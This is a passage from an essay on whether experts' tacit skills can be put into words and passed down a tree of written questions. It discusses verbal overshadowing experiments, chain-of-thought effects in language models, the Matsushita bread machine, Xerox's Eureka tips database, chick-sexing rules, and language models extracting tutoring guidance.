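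A worker can avoid some of the reading by delegating, which means treating a term as a label and asking someone else whether a particular object fits its definition, without learning what the definition says. But the number of questions can grow very fast. If each definition requires checking the previous one for two different parts of the object, one question about the fortieth term leads to two about the thirty-ninth, four about the thirty-eighth and about 550 billion about the first. Most real chains would branch less than this, and workers could reuse an answer when a question came up again.

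Discovering that a concept is relevant is harder to delegate. In the puzzle about the street of houses, an experienced mathematician sees a Pell equation almost at once. A tree without such a mathematician could give each of 10,000 workers a different encyclopedia entry and ask whether it fits the puzzle. The worker with the entry on Pell equations would probably say no, because the resemblance appears only after someone has turned the puzzle into algebra and rearranged it. People are more likely to do that if they know what they are aiming for.

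A language model can read 12,000 words in seconds, and its training has already covered most concepts that textbooks define. For a model, the ten-minute limit matters mainly if developers impose a similar limit to keep each step short enough for people to check. But a person checking a step that uses the fortieth concept has to understand that concept too, and may need the 50 minutes of reading to do so.

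## When putting a skill into words makes it worse

Asking an expert can save a worker hours of reading about concepts the expert already knows, but answering may make the expert worse at the skill. Psychologists use the term verbal overshadowing for cases where describing something makes a person worse at a later task that depends on it, such as recognising a face they have just described. Polanyi thought that people lose their grasp of a whole when they focus on its parts, and experiments on verbal overshadowing measure this loss.

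### Describing a bank robber

In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a short video of a staged bank robbery. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, half of them wrote a description of the robber and the others listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then looked for the robber in a line-up of eight photographs. Of those who had listed capitals, 64% picked him, compared with 39% of those who had described him.

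The samples were small, and later studies tended to find weaker effects. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories with the original video and photographs. Their instructions mistakenly had people describe the robber right after the video and do the 20-minute filler task afterwards. This order was close to that of another 1990 experiment, not the one they had meant to copy. After one laboratory noticed the mistake, 22 laboratories ran the study again in the intended order.

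The mistake was useful because it allowed a comparison of two timings. Describing the robber immediately lowered the share of participants who picked him by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). Describing him after 20 minutes, just before the line-up, lowered it by 16 points (12.1 to 20.5), and all 22 laboratories found a drop. The table also includes two more experiments, reported by Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, that used six photographs instead of eight.

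| Experiment | When people described the robber | Picked him without describing him | Picked him after describing him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Just before the line-up | 64% | 39% |
| 1990 | Straight after the video | 71% | 49% |
| 2014 | Just before the line-up | 54% | 38% |
| 2014 | Straight after the video | 55% | 51% |
| Wilson and colleagues | Just before the line-up | 62% | 38% |
| Wilson and colleagues | Straight after the video | 49% | 52% |

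Changing the order of the tasks altered two delays at once, so Alogna and colleagues could not tell which mattered. The harm might come from describing a face after the memory of it has begun to fade, or from going straight from the description to the line-up. Real witnesses seldom describe a criminal within minutes of the crime, but they also seldom see a line-up within minutes of describing him, so the study leaves it unclear how much the police should worry about this harm.

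People who pick the robber less often may remember him less well, or they may be more reluctant to pick anyone. The earlier experiments could not separate these possibilities, because the robber was in every line-up. Wilson and colleagues therefore gave about half their participants a line-up without him. People who had described him just before the line-up picked any given innocent man slightly less often than the others did (7% against 9%), so they had become a little more cautious. But they had also become worse at telling the robber from the other men, unlike people who had described him straight after the video.

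Wilson and colleagues then gave each of 128 people who had never seen the video one description and asked them to find the robber among eight photographs. Readers of the immediate descriptions succeeded 14% of the time and readers of the delayed ones 3%, compared with about 13% for guessing. In the 2014 replication, people who had seen the robber and described him immediately picked him 51% of the time. So the writers knew far more than they conveyed in five minutes of writing. But the readers couldn't ask questions, and a reader who could see the eight photographs might have asked about the features that distinguished them.

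### Wine, golf and puzzles

Faces are a poor model of expertise because almost everyone recognises them well and describes them badly. Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, tested 107 people with different experience of red wine. They classed 39 as novices, who drank it less than once a month, 43 as regular drinkers with little or no training, and 25 as experts, most of whom had worked in the wine trade. Everyone tasted a wine from an opaque cup and spent four minutes either describing it or doing a crossword. They then tasted four wines and rated how sure they were that each was the one they had tried.

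Only the regular drinkers did worse after describing the wine. The experts' scores hardly changed, and the novices' rose, possibly by chance. Among people who did the crossword, regular drinkers recognised the wine about as well as experts, but averaged 1.9 on a short quiz about wine, compared with the experts' 3.8. Melcher and Schooler concluded that describing the wine had made the regular drinkers rely on their poor ability to talk about taste instead of their good ability to taste.

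The effect disappeared when everyone repeated the task with a second set of wines, so it is fragile. The wine experts had also chosen their careers, so they might differ from other drinkers in more than vocabulary. Melcher and Schooler later avoided that problem by training people to recognise mushrooms (*Perceptual and conceptual training mediate the verbal overshadowing effect*). According to Chin and Schooler's *Why do words hurt?* (2008), describing a mushroom impaired people with perceptual training and helped those who had learned concepts they could put into words.

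Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson found a similar pattern in a physical skill in 2008. The University Record's *Overthinking and motor skills* explains that 80 golfers learned an unusual putt, then spent several minutes either describing it or doing something unrelated before trying it again. They had to practise until they holed it three times in a row. Live Science's *Golf Tip* reports that the golfers who had described the putt needed twice as many attempts to hole it afterwards. Describing it made the more skilled golfers worse but did not affect the less skilled ones in this way.

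The more skilled golfers, like the regular wine drinkers, were only of intermediate ability. Anderson suggested in the University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?* that professionals with a lot of practice talking about their technique might suffer less. In *The effects of conscious processing on golf putting proficiency and kinematics*, Toner and Moran asked expert golfers to make technical adjustments to their stroke. This changed the timing of the stroke, but the experts holed as many putts as before. The result counts against the idea that conscious attention always ruins a skill, but it doesn't contradict Flegal and Anderson's finding, because these golfers were thinking about their movements rather than describing them.

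The evidence is weaker for insight problems, which people solve by seeing the question in a new way. An example is the riddle of how a man could marry twenty women in the same town without breaking the law, to which the answer is that he is a priest. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks found in 1993 that people who put their thoughts into words while working solved fewer insight problems, but did as well as others on problems that can be solved by step-by-step analysis. In 2010 Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty compared 40 people who talked as they worked with 40 who stayed silent. Talking did more harm on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but no more on insight problems than on others. The harm may depend on whether the material suits words, and have little to do with whether the problem requires insight.

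Giving reasons can also change what people prefer. Chin and Schooler describe an experiment in which some participants tasted strawberry jams and wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Their ratings were further from expert tasters' ratings than those of people who simply tasted the jams.

### Why words might do harm

Psychologists have proposed three explanations, and they have different implications for an expert who answers written subquestions.

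According to the content account, the harm comes from what people write. A witness who writes that the robber had a thin nose may later remember the sentence better than the nose, and look for a thin-nosed man. In *The influence of retrieval processes in verbal overshadowing*, Meissner, Brigham and Kelley found the most harm when they made people fill 25 lines with description, even if it felt like guessing. Wilson and colleagues found that descriptions written after 20 minutes contained fewer of the details that set the robber apart from the other men, which may explain why late descriptions do more damage. If this account is right, an expert is at risk mainly when a questioner presses for more detail than she can honestly give, and only in later judgments about the thing she described. A questioner who accepts "I can't say" should do less harm.

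But describing one thing can impair memory for another. In experiments that Chin and Schooler review, describing a car made people worse at recognising a face, and describing the last of 13 faces made them worse at recognising the other 12. Many studies also found no link between how well people described a face and how well they recognised it.

According to the processing account, describing a face gets people into the habit of examining features one at a time, although they recognise faces better by taking them in as a whole. Macrae and Lewis produced a similar effect without any description. They showed people large letters made up of small ones, such as an S composed of tiny Js. People who named the small letters were then worse at finding the robber than a control group, and people who named the large letters were better. This account is more worrying for a tree of questions, because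 a nurse who has just answered separate questions about one patient's breathing, skin and behaviour might also judge the next patient less accurately, even though nobody has asked her about him. The effect should fade, though, and in one experiment listening to music after the description removed it. Chin and Schooler acknowledge that few researchers had directly measured whether describing things shifts people's attention from wholes to parts.

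According to the criterion account, describing a face leaves the memory undamaged but makes people more cautious, perhaps because they realise how little they can say about it. Clare and Lewandowsky found no harm when they removed the option of saying that the robber was not in the line-up, although other researchers have found harm without that option. An expert affected in this way would still see the danger but be slower to raise the alarm. A nurse, for example, would reply "nothing alarming" more often. Asking her to rank her patients by how much they worry her avoids this problem, because a ranking doesn't depend on how worried she must be before she reports a concern.

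Wilson's results suggest that caution and poorer discrimination can occur together. Chin and Schooler expected different mechanisms to operate in different situations, which seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

Psychologists study thinking by asking people to talk while they solve problems, a method that would teach them little if talking always interfered with thinking. K. Anders Ericsson, who helped develop the method, distinguishes saying whatever comes to mind from describing or explaining something on request. Ericsson (2002) argued that his procedures avoid overshadowing because people express their thoughts freely, whereas in the overshadowing experiments researchers tell people what to describe.

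In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, comparing people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud made almost no difference to how well people did, though it tended to slow them down. When researchers asked for descriptions or explanations, performance improved on average, whereas the research on faces and wine alone would lead one to expect it to get worse.

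The two sets of results are compatible if the effect of putting a skill into words depends on the task. Explaining each move in a logic puzzle may help someone notice a mistake, while describing the taste of a wine gives them nothing to correct. Averages can also hide differences between people. Chin and Schooler cite an experiment in which thinking aloud impaired performance on reasoning problems for East Asian Americans but not for European Americans. Even in golf, talking while playing need not indicate a lack of skill. *Cognitive Mediation of Putting* had golfers think aloud and concluded that skilled players rely on deliberate planning and analysis, which they can report.

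So a questioner who wants to know how an expert works may learn more, at less risk, from a running commentary than from a list of features. A commentary will still omit whatever the expert never consciously thinks about.

### When language models reason in words

Language models often become more accurate when they write out their reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought). In 2024, researchers tested models on several tasks that people do worse when they think in words. According to the summary in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), reasoning made models less accurate at recognising faces, learning a category from examples and learning an artificial grammar. In a grammar task, the learner sees strings of letters generated by hidden rules and judges whether new strings follow them. The largest drop was 36 percentage points, between GPT-4o answering directly and o1-preview,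 a model trained to reason first. Because these are different models, the reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

A cleaner comparison is now possible because many models let users switch reasoning on and off without changing anything else. *SyntaxBench* (2026) made this comparison on tasks that depend on individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. With one example to learn from, Qwen3.6-27B was less accurate with reasoning than without it, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always reasons, found the longest string in a list 99.8% of the time. *SyntaxBench* suggests that reasoning does harm by disturbing the format of answers the models could already get right. That is a more mundane fault than verbal overshadowing, and recognising palindromes is hardly a tacit skill, since anyone can state the rule.

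Reasoning before answering sometimes makes no difference to a model's weakness. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models judge sources of varying quality. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B gave sources with specious figures nearly as much weight as sources with plausible methods, whether or not they reasoned first. The mistake arose before the written reasoning began, but a supervisor who read that reasoning could easily take it for a careful check.

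*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds that models' accuracy typically rises as their reasoning gets longer, then peaks and falls. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared short and long versions of the same reasoning on numerical problems. The long versions helped more, and in 29 of 32 comparisons their advantage was larger when the text did not already contain the answer, so the models were not just copying the answer.

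These tests suggest that the harm from reasoning in words depends on the model and the task, so developers have to measure it. This matters for factored cognition, which requires written steps whether or not they help. The tests do not show whether current models still do worse at hidden grammars when they reason, because they used different tasks from the 2024 tests.

### Asking for the judgment first

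In the experiments on faces, wine and putting, people did worse on tasks that came after they had described something. A questioner can avoid this harm by asking for the expert's judgment before the reasons. The Mayo nurses' score from 0 to 4 would suit this well, because a nurse can give it in a second before explaining it. She should also say how sure she is. When Wilson's witnesses picked a suspect with high confidence just after the describing or listing task, they were right 91% of the time if they had described the robber and 95% if they had not, so confidence was still informative even when describing had done harm.

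A tree of questions normally collects answers about the parts before anyone judges the whole. If one expert answers all the questions, the overall question should come first. Alternatively, one expert could answer the questions about the parts and another could judge the whole. Copies of a language model make this easy, since a fresh copy has no memory of describing the parts.

Once an expert has written down her reasons, the questioner can compare them with her judgment. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a risk score of 4 but writes only that he is a little pale and quieter than yesterday, and a colleague who reads those reasons without seeing her score gives him a 1. She may have noticed something she did not write down, or she may be overreacting. The questioner can ask what would have to change for her to lower the score to 2, which may bring out the missing sign. If she can't answer, a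 record of earlier cases would show whether patients like this one more often deteriorated, as her scores implied, or recovered, as her reasons implied.

Asking for the judgment first can mean getting a worse one when explaining would have improved it, as it did on average in the studies Fox and colleagues pooled. The expert may also defend a hasty answer because she has committed herself to it, and the reasons experts give are often incomplete. The questioner can let her revise her judgment after explaining it, as long as both versions are recorded. If she changed her mind because she found an error in a calculation, the second answer is probably better. If she was recognising a face or a taste and changed her mind only because she could not justify her first answer, the first deserves more weight.

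## Converting tacit into explicit knowledge in organizations

Experts eventually leave, so a company may want their knowledge in writing even if describing their work makes them worse at it for a while. The best-known theory of how companies can do this comes from *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), in which the management theorists Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi argued that companies create knowledge by converting it between tacit and explicit forms in four modes.

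| Mode | What goes in | What comes out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialization | One person's tacit knowledge | Another person's tacit knowledge | An apprentice watches and imitates a master baker |
| Externalization | Tacit knowledge | Concepts, models, metaphors or analogies | Honda's designers develop a new car from the phrase "Automobile Evolution" |
| Combination | Several pieces of explicit knowledge | A new document or system | An employee writes a report |
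| Internalization | Explicit knowledge | Tacit knowledge | Workers try out a plan for shorter hours for a month to learn what it feels like |

In this theory a company repeatedly goes through the modes in order, building each time on what it learned before. Gourlay, in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, points out that only externalization and internalization convert knowledge between tacit and explicit forms. Socialization passes a skill from one person to another, and combination rearranges what people have already stated. Workers in a tree of written questions can combine one another's answers, but they can't watch or imitate an expert, so they depend on externalization for anything the expert has not yet put into words.

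### The bread-making machine

Nonaka and Takeuchi's main example is Matsushita's Home Bakery, the first fully automatic home bread-making machine, which went on sale in Japan in 1987. An early prototype made poor bread, and a master baker could not tell the development team what they needed to know. According to the passage of their book that Tsoukas reprints, a software developer named Ikuko Tanaka therefore trained with the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel. At first her bread came out quite different from his, although they used the same ingredients. One day she noticed that he was twisting the dough as well as stretching it.

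Tanaka described the movement to Matsushita's engineers as a "twisting stretch". The phrase was not enough for people who had never touched dough, so the engineers went to the hotel to knead and bake too. Tanaka then told them to make the machine's propeller move faster or more strongly, and they adjusted it. They also added ribs inside the case, which stretched the dough by holding it back as the propeller turned. After a year of trial and error, the team had a design that, according to Nonaka and Takeuchi, reproduced the baker's technique and the quality of bread Tanaka had learned to make.

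Nonaka and Takeuchi say that Tanaka translated the kneading skill into explicit knowledge, but "twisting stretch" is closer to one of Polanyi's maxims, since it doesn't specify how hard to twist or when to stop. Her corrections supplied much of what the phrase left out. She knew when to say "faster" because she could recognise dough that was not yet right. An expert could send such corrections by letter only if she had some way to examine each batch.

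She also discovered the twist by watching the baker, so the story does not show that he could have put it into words. Perhaps he would have mentioned it if someone had asked him to describe every movement of his hands.

### Translating a skill or drawing attention to it

Tsoukas objects that Nonaka and Takeuchi treat tacit knowledge as a set of rules that nobody has stated yet, which would make an apprenticeship just another way to learn what a manual could contain. He thinks Tanaka learned more than that, much as a pianist acquires artistry as well as technique. Following Polanyi's account of attention, he says she could later describe only the technical part of her kneading, and the rest shows only in the bread she makes.

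He argues that Tanaka's phrase was so useful because people teach practical work by drawing one another's attention to things, with remarks such as "look at this" or "compare this to that". The baker had done this for Tanaka, and she did it for the engineers with her phrase. This explanation fits the story better than translation does, because the engineers had to handle dough themselves before they understood the skill. But the story doesn't show that the rest of her skill was impossible to state, since the team needed only enough of it to build a machine.

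Hadjimichael and Tsoukas reviewed 177 studies in *Towards a Better Understanding of Tacit Knowledge in Organizations* and found three views of how tacit and explicit knowledge are related, which they illustrate with a bread recipe. Some researchers regard the recipe as the baker's tacit knowledge in another form. Others say that cooks must combine the recipe with their own tacit knowledge, such as how to make the movements it calls for. Tsoukas and others consider the recipe an account of what the baker does, which he gives in a new context and can never complete. On the last two views, a recipe works only for a cook who can supply what it leaves out.

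### How good is the evidence?

Gourlay accepts that some of Nonaka's modes are plausible but argues that simpler explanations fit all the evidence for them. For example, to show that Honda's designers externalized their ideas, Nonaka would need evidence that they already held those ideas tacitly, and he presented none. Managers also reported that they learned customers' unspoken wishes by talking with them. Gourlay suggests mapping the beliefs of both groups to see whether ideas that customers held but never stated later appeared in the managers' thinking.

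The bread machine provides better evidence, but Nonaka and Takeuchi describe the problem sometimes as taste and sometimes as kneading. Gourlay says that taste depends on the ingredients, the baking and how the dough matures, not on kneading. The team may therefore have solved the taste problem by accident while changing other things. Nonaka and von Krogh (2009), in *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, describe the difficulty as mixing the dough enough and making it light and airy, which kneading could well affect. Baking loaves with and without the ribs, with everything else the same, would have shown how much the twist mattered.

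Gourlay's simpler explanation is that Tanaka learned by doing and the engineers designed a new way to make bread. He compares this to flight, which people achieved by changing the problem after failing to imitate birds. Kneading was also a promising step to mechanize, since machines were already kneading large quantities of dough in Britain in the 1940s, while much of the rest of bread-making remained a craft.

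### What the machine leaves to people

In *The bread-making machine*, Collins and Ribeiro (2007) made bread with and without a breadmaker and compared what people did each time, to test the claim that Matsushita had captured the baker's knowledge. They used a distinction Collins had drawn with Martin Kusch between "mimeomorphic" and "polimorphic" actions. People can perform a mimeomorphic action, such as turning dough at a steady speed, in the same way every time, so a description of the movements matches what they do. A polimorphic action, such as choosing bread to suit one's guests, has to vary with the circumstances, so a description of one performance is a poor guide to the next.

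Collins and Ribeiro concluded that the breadmaker mimics only a few of the baker's actions and replaces some others with different ones, while people do the rest. For example, the owner has to measure the ingredients and judge whether the loaf is good enough to serve. Millers help by selling flour that varies little between bags, so the dough rarely behaves unexpectedly. Collins and Ribeiro call the breadmaker a "social prosthesis", which works because people have adapted the world around it.

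A manager could accept all this and still be satisfied. Matsushita wanted a machine that customers would buy, and a useful substitute for the baker's skill was enough. Gourlay likewise says the designers cared about the skill only as far as it helped them solve an engineering problem. Nonaka and von Krogh define knowledge partly as a capacity to act, and say conversion increases this capacity. By that standard the project succeeded, since the company could now make a machine it could not make before.

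This defends the project well but the word "conversion" less well, because a substitute need not contain anything the baker knew. The machine reproduces his performance for a limited range of loaves without transmitting his expertise to anyone. A blind tasting of both kinds of bread could test how well it does so. Managers' approval is a less reliable test, because it can depend on things unrelated to whether the team understood kneading, such as price. Gourlay notes that in Nonaka's theory managers "justify" new knowledge against the company's own criteria, and that an improved prototype failed because it cost too much.

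### Stories and tips at Xerox

Photocopier technicians at Xerox shared what they knew by talking, long before the company had a good way to collect it in writing. Julian Orr, a researcher at the company's Palo Alto Research Center, described their work in a 1996 book, which *Reproducing Knowledge* (Cox, 2007) compares with later accounts. When technicians knew many facts about a faulty machine but could not make sense of them, they told one another "war stories" about similar repairs. A story might suggest another interpretation, and the listeners knew how competent the teller was. Outsiders found the stories hard to follow because technicians left out whatever their colleagues took for granted.

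Xerox managers expected technicians to follow the manual, which did not cover every fault. One of the company's first reactions to Orr's findings was to put up posters telling technicians not to waste time on war stories. Orr's solution was to give technicians radios so they could keep talking when they were apart.

Xerox also developed Eureka, a database of repair tips. Whalen and Bobrow (2011), in *Communal knowledge sharing*, recall that it started as an expert system that ran on technicians' laptops and diagnosed faults. When the researchers watched technicians at work, they found that the technicians needed help with problems that had no standard solution, rather than those already in the manual, and that they often invented solutions of their own. In Eureka, technicians entered each problem with its cause and solution, and experts checked the entries. Technicians were not paid for their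 tips, but could earn a reputation among colleagues around the world.

*Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge*, an article in the trade magazine KMWorld, describes a case in São Paulo where technicians were about to replace a $40,000 colour copier. They found a tip from Canada to replace a 90-cent connector, which fixed the machine. Xerox then sent the tip to its manufacturing staff so they could address the fault at its source.

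The tip could be short because its readers already knew how to find and replace a connector. They also had the faulty copier in front of them, so they could check the advice for less than a dollar without knowing whether its author was competent. This one success doesn't show how often tips failed or how long technicians spent looking for them.

Cox accepts that Eureka works and has saved Xerox money, but argues that it holds only the more manageable part of what technicians know. Orr had found that technicians spent much of their time "fixing the customer", and that each machine had its own history. Eureka's entries cover only technical faults and have to apply anywhere in the world. They also can't replace a conversation in which several technicians work out what is wrong. An entry helps someone who can describe the fault well enough to find it, whereas technicians told war stories when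 they could not yet say what the problem was. A worker who has to write a subquestion about a puzzling machine can't yet say what the problem is either.

Xerox also had reasons to publicise Eureka as a success. It offered the system for sale, and in 1996 it hired a public relations agency, which recommended using the research centre's projects to improve the company's image. Cox guesses that Eureka was one of the projects the agency picked. He had no direct knowledge of events at Xerox and worked from published accounts.

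### An agent that questions simulated employees

Eureka depended on technicians to volunteer their tips. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) instead had a language-model agent ask for information. The agent had to describe a table of data, including what each column meant, what type of data it held and which columns might be useful for machine learning. The team simulated companies with 20, 75 or 200 employees and used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, for both the agent and the employees.

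At the start, one employee in each company knew everything about the table. The facts about each column then spread separately through the company, like an infection that becomes less contagious over time, so some employees learned about several columns and others about none. Each employee received a written background describing their job, their personality, the facts they knew and some of what their contacts knew.

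The agent began with a random employee at the bottom of the hierarchy. After each answer it did the following:

1. It rewrote its description of the table.
2. It scored the description out of 10 and listed what was missing.
3. It decided whether to ask the same employee another question or move on, giving priority to anyone an employee had mentioned.

The agent achieved "full-knowledge recall" in 820 of the 864 simulations (94.9%), which means only that the final description mentioned every column. The agent knew the table's name and columns from the start, so it could meet this standard without finding out what any of them meant. In the other 44 simulations, the description mentioned about 77% of the columns on average.

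Zuin's team also had a language model compare the description of each column with the original. On scales from 1 to 5, the descriptions averaged 4.37 for faithfulness but only 2.65 for coherence. The agent rated its own descriptions 7.43 out of 10 on average, but 6.75 when it could see the originals, so the first rating was somewhat too high.

The system reached the one employee who knew everything in 48% of simulations of the smallest companies and 14% of simulations of the largest, but its descriptions were almost equally faithful whether or not it did. It contacted employees an average of 36 times in the largest companies, counting repeat visits, and about nine times in the smallest.

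Zuin and colleagues describe the knowledge their agent collected as tacit, but every fact existed as text before the questioning began. The agent's difficulty was finding out who knew what, so the simulation tested its ability to gather scattered relational knowledge. To simulate the Osaka baker's kneading in the same way, the team would first have had to write the skill down to give it to the simulated staff.

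The result is still encouraging for work that depends on facts known to different people. Li's teams of language models often failed to pool what their members knew, but here a single agent asked the questions, gathered the answers and looked for gaps. It also kept its findings in a written description, which a worker with limited context could take over if it was short enough to read.

Zuin's team has begun testing the agent on real employees at Kunumi, the company where the team works. They report that documentation has improved but give no figures. Unlike the simulated employees, who had a written list of what they knew, real employees may be too busy to answer or may not realise that they know anything worth mentioning.

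## Inferring an expert's rules from what the expert does

Employees cannot report useful knowledge that they do not realise they have, but someone who watches them work may notice it. Tanaka discovered the twist in the Osaka baker's kneading by watching his hands. So an observer may be able to describe a skill that the expert cannot. Polanyi's "cannot tell" can mean either that the expert cannot put the skill into words or that nobody can.

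An observer can look for an expert's rule in four steps:

1. Collect cases that both an expert and a novice have handled.
2. Look for something the expert does differently, or for a feature of the cases that goes with the expert's decisions.
3. Write the difference down as an instruction.
4. Give the instruction to new novices, and see whether they handle fresh cases better than novices who did not get it.

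If beginners do better with the instruction, it is useful, but the expert may still work in another way. For example, a thermometer helps a beginner make custard, though a practised cook judges by eye when it is done.

### Sorting day-old chicks

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after hatching, because males lay no eggs and cost money to feed. The obvious differences, such as the rooster's comb, take about a month to appear. In the late 1920s the Japanese found a way to tell much earlier, by gently pressing open the chick's vent and looking at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. Professional chick sexers can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour this way with over 98% accuracy, looking at each bead for about half a second.

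Chicken sexing soon seemed mysterious. An early article in Canadian Poultry Magazine describes letters asking whether only a few Japanese people with "an extra sense of the power of deduction" could learn it. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), expert sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

The psychologist Irving Biederman studied 18 textbook photographs of chicks' beads, half of them male, on and off for almost twenty years without finding what distinguished the sexes. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes how he and Margaret Shiffrar then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sorted 55 million chicks over 50 years. They watched him work and asked him to circle the important part of each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they saw that male beads bulged outward and female beads were flat or curved inward. They sketched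 the shapes for Carlson, and he agreed that this was the difference.

So the rule came only partly from observation. Carlson identified where to look, and the psychologists described what was there. Some of the other sexers they met already called males "round" and females "pointy", so sexers had put part of the rule into words before anyone studied it.

Biederman and Shiffrar put the rule on a single sheet with a few sketches. They compared a male bead to a ball or a watermelon, and a female one to an upside-down pine tree or something flattish. Novices classified 60.5% of the 18 photographs correctly by intuition, and 84% after about a minute with the sheet. Novices at another university, who classified the photographs twice without the sheet, went from 59% to 54%. Five professionals averaged 72%.

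The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the photographs, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This suggests that professionals rely on the same feature as the instructed novices, though the photographs themselves may have caused some of the shared mistakes. In one, the angle makes an inward curve look like a bulge, and all five professionals got it wrong.

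The test differed from the professionals' usual work, so it doesn't show that a minute of reading makes a better chick sexer than decades of experience. The photographs came from articles meant to show rare and difficult types, and none of the professionals had ever used pictures. With a live chick they can vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the photographs by how common each type is, the professionals' expected score rose to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%. The novices never had to handle a bird, which takes a delicate touch, or decide in half a second.

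Biederman and Shiffrar also tested the rule on the photographs in which they had found it. A rule chosen because it fits 18 pictures may fit them partly by luck. Among 1,000 irrelevant features, each with an even chance of matching any picture, about four would match at least 15 of the 18. Carlson's agreement and the other sexers' descriptions make luck an unlikely explanation for this rule, but testing it on new photographs would have shown more accurately how well it works.

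Even 90% accuracy would have been too low for a hatchery. In the 1960s one hatchery paid sexers a cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. At 90% accuracy, a novice would have lost about $26 on every 1,000 chicks, whereas a professional at 99.4% would have earned nearly $8. The professionals estimated that they took two or three months to reach 95% accuracy but two to six years to reach their best, and much of the extra time went on rare types. One professional put the number of types at 45 for each sex, and another had heard that there were over 1,000. Feigenbaum's worry about "ten thousand special cases" applies to the last few percentage points of accuracy, while one sentence covers most of the rest. Biederman and Shiffrar thought an album of rare types might shorten the training, but they did not test this.

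The rule was easy to state because it depends on a contrast that people see at once. People can recognize a bulge from almost any angle, but they are slow and inaccurate at judging lengths or degrees of curvature. Biederman and Shiffrar give a similar rule for drawings of seven tanks, in which only the Warsaw Pact tanks have turrets with completely rounded backs. They accept that some skills may involve no such contrast, so that learners have to weigh many cues together. The nurse's judgment of a deteriorating patient seems closer to this second kind of skill.

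### What surgeons leave out

Experts also omit things they could say if asked. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) concerns cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed three experts teaching it and compared what they said with a reference list of 46 steps, which the researchers compiled from interviews with three other surgeons.

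| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average share the teachers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The teachers explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. A student could have learned from them that a step was necessary without learning how to do it.

The researchers then questioned the same experts using cognitive task analysis, the kind of structured interview that Militello used with nurses. When the experts recalled the procedure without prompting, they described an average of 20 of the 46 steps. With prompting, they described 31. They therefore added 11 of the 26 missing steps, a little over 40%, but still left out 15.

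With so few surgeons, these percentages are rough. The list also came at least partly from interviews, so it may lack steps that no surgeon thought to mention. But the results still show that experts can omit different steps, so a questioner may learn more by interviewing several experts than by pressing one. A film of an operation would reveal many of the missing actions, but it would help less with decisions, because a viewer can't see what the surgeon considered and rejected.

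### Guidance from 320 tutoring conversations

Language models can now do the observer's work of comparing experts with novices and writing down the difference. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They took conversations between tutors and children in the first to fifth grades from an earlier study by Wang and colleagues. Each conversation ends with a child's mistake, the reply a novice tutor gave, and the reply an expert teacher would have given instead.

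In one conversation, a child was told that Mike has 4 cookies and eats 3, and answered that Mike has 10 left. The novice praised the attempt and awarded a point. The expert also praised it, but then suggested drawing 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike ate.

Wang's team had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned the tutors' own account of their skill into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step came with a list of options, such as "careless" or "guess" for the type of error.

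Cho and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, the most it could read at once, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. It produced eight steps. A tutor should identify the mistake, acknowledge the child's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give a corrective example, invite another attempt, check understanding and end with encouragement. For comparison, the team also had GPT-4o write guidance without seeing any conversations, and then write guidance based on the conversations but limited to three steps, like the experts' account.

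They then recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics and assigned each at random to receive one kind of guidance or none. After exclusions, each group had 85 to 99 people. Everyone saw the same three examples of expert replies and then wrote replies to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below that of expert teachers who had replied to the same mistakes.

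| Guidance | Expert–novice gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.13 to 1.56 |
| GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.48 | −0.24 to 1.21 |
| GPT-4o, with conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 | −0.25 to 1.18 |
| Experts' own account | 0.43 | −0.28 to 1.13 |
| GPT-4o, with conversations | −0.09 | −0.78 to 0.61 |

Novices with the eight steps scored slightly higher than the experts, but the interval is too wide to establish that they were as good. They clearly outscored novices with the experts' own account, by about half a point.

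Most of that half point came from caring, on which the eight steps scored 0.82 points higher than the experts' account. The difference in usefulness was small enough to be chance. The eight steps include a plain instruction to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of the replies from novices who had them opened with something like "Good try". The experts had also mentioned encouragement, but only as one option in a long list. So the experts had put this knowledge into words, and the eight steps presented it in a form that a beginner could follow.

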